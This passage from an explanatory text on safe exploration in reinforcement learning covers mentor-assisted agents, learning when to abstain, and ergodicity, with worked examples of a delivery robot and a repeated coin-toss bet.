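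A person may be unable to label actions but still know how to behave. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves its exploration to a mentor. At each step, Mentee estimates how much it would learn by watching the mentor for a while, and the more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. The rest of the time, it does what it believes is best. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so the amount it can learn is limited and the probability of handing over control falls to zero. In any computable environment, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor in the long run.

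That is a lower standard than optimality. Exploration is as safe as the mentor's own behavior, but Mentee can still walk into a trap when it acts on a mistaken belief. Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a grid of 100 squares, where each square held a permanent trap with probability 0.2. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps.

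According to Cohen and colleagues, Kosoy showed that in environments with a finite number of states, an agent's total regret stays finite if a mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action. The agent takes an action in a state only after seeing the mentor take it there.

### Declining to act

A learner that cannot ask for help may still be able to abstain. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, the learner has a policy that works well in familiar situations. In each round it faces a new situation and either follows the policy or abstains. Abstaining earns 0, while following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose an unlimited amount. The reward for following the policy changes by at most L per unit of distance between situations, and it is positive in the most familiar situation.

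The paper's algorithm sets a boundary at distance ln T from the familiar situation, where T is the number of rounds. Outside the boundary it always abstains. Inside, it follows the policy until the data show that doing so is harmful in that neighborhood. It is therefore optimistic only where the harm from a mistake is limited. With a million rounds the distance is about 14, so if L is 1, a single mistake loses at most about 14 points.

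For any fixed distribution of situations, the regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. With n features describing each situation, it grows roughly as T^((n+1)/(n+2)), plus the number of rounds spent outside the boundary. This is slow progress. With one feature, a million rounds and the constants set to 1, the first term is 10,000, but including the omitted logarithms raises it to 1.9 million, which is more than the loss of at most a million from never acting.

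The paper also shows that the learner needs both caution and some familiar situations. A learner that acts in the first round regardless of the situation can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. If every situation is extremely unfamiliar, no learner can guarantee that its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The model allows huge losses but no true traps, since a long enough run can make up for any single loss.

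### One life or many

Most guarantees in this field concern averages, which may not reflect what happens to a single learner. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, call a reward process "ergodic" if the average reward across many agents at one moment equals one agent's average reward over an unlimited lifetime.

In one example, a delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but leads through a crowd, where someone wrecks the robot on 1% of trips. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average, and the safe one earns 80. If a thousand robots each make one trip by the direct route, about ten are lost, but the owner still earns more in total than by the safe route. A single robot that takes the direct route a thousand times has a 0.004% chance of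 surviving.

The error comes mainly from looking only one trip ahead, and less from averaging. When the trips lost after a wreck are counted, the average total for many robots over n trips is 8,910 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ) points by the direct route and 80n by the safe route. The safe route has the higher average once n reaches 23. The direct route still satisfies the weaker of Baumann and colleagues' two definitions of ergodicity, which compares the average over robots with the average over time only in the long run. Every robot on that route eventually stops earning, so both averages fall to zero.

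A longer horizon doesn't remove the problem in their other example. An agent starts with 100 points and repeatedly stakes all of them on a coin toss. Heads adds 50% and tails takes away 40%, so the average across agents grows by 5% per toss and reaches about 13,150 points after 100 tosses. But one head and one tail multiply the total by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so an agent with 50 of each ends up with about half a point. Only 14% of agents finish with more than they started with, and a few very lucky ones account for the high average. Staking a quarter of the points each time gives a much lower average, but an agent with 50 heads and 50 tails then ends up with 186 points.

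PPO, a standard learning method, also lost points when researchers trained it on this game. Baumann and colleagues describe three remedies: transforming the rewards so that their average reflects long-term growth, adding an estimate of the growth rate to the objective, and training on many tosses in a row. Each improved agents' results in the game, but researchers have tried them only in fairly simple environments.

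The slope on Mars poses the same problem in another form. Half of the rover's attempts succeed on average across all the slopes it considers possible. But the rover is on only one of those slopes, and if it can't climb that one, being able to climb the others doesn't help.
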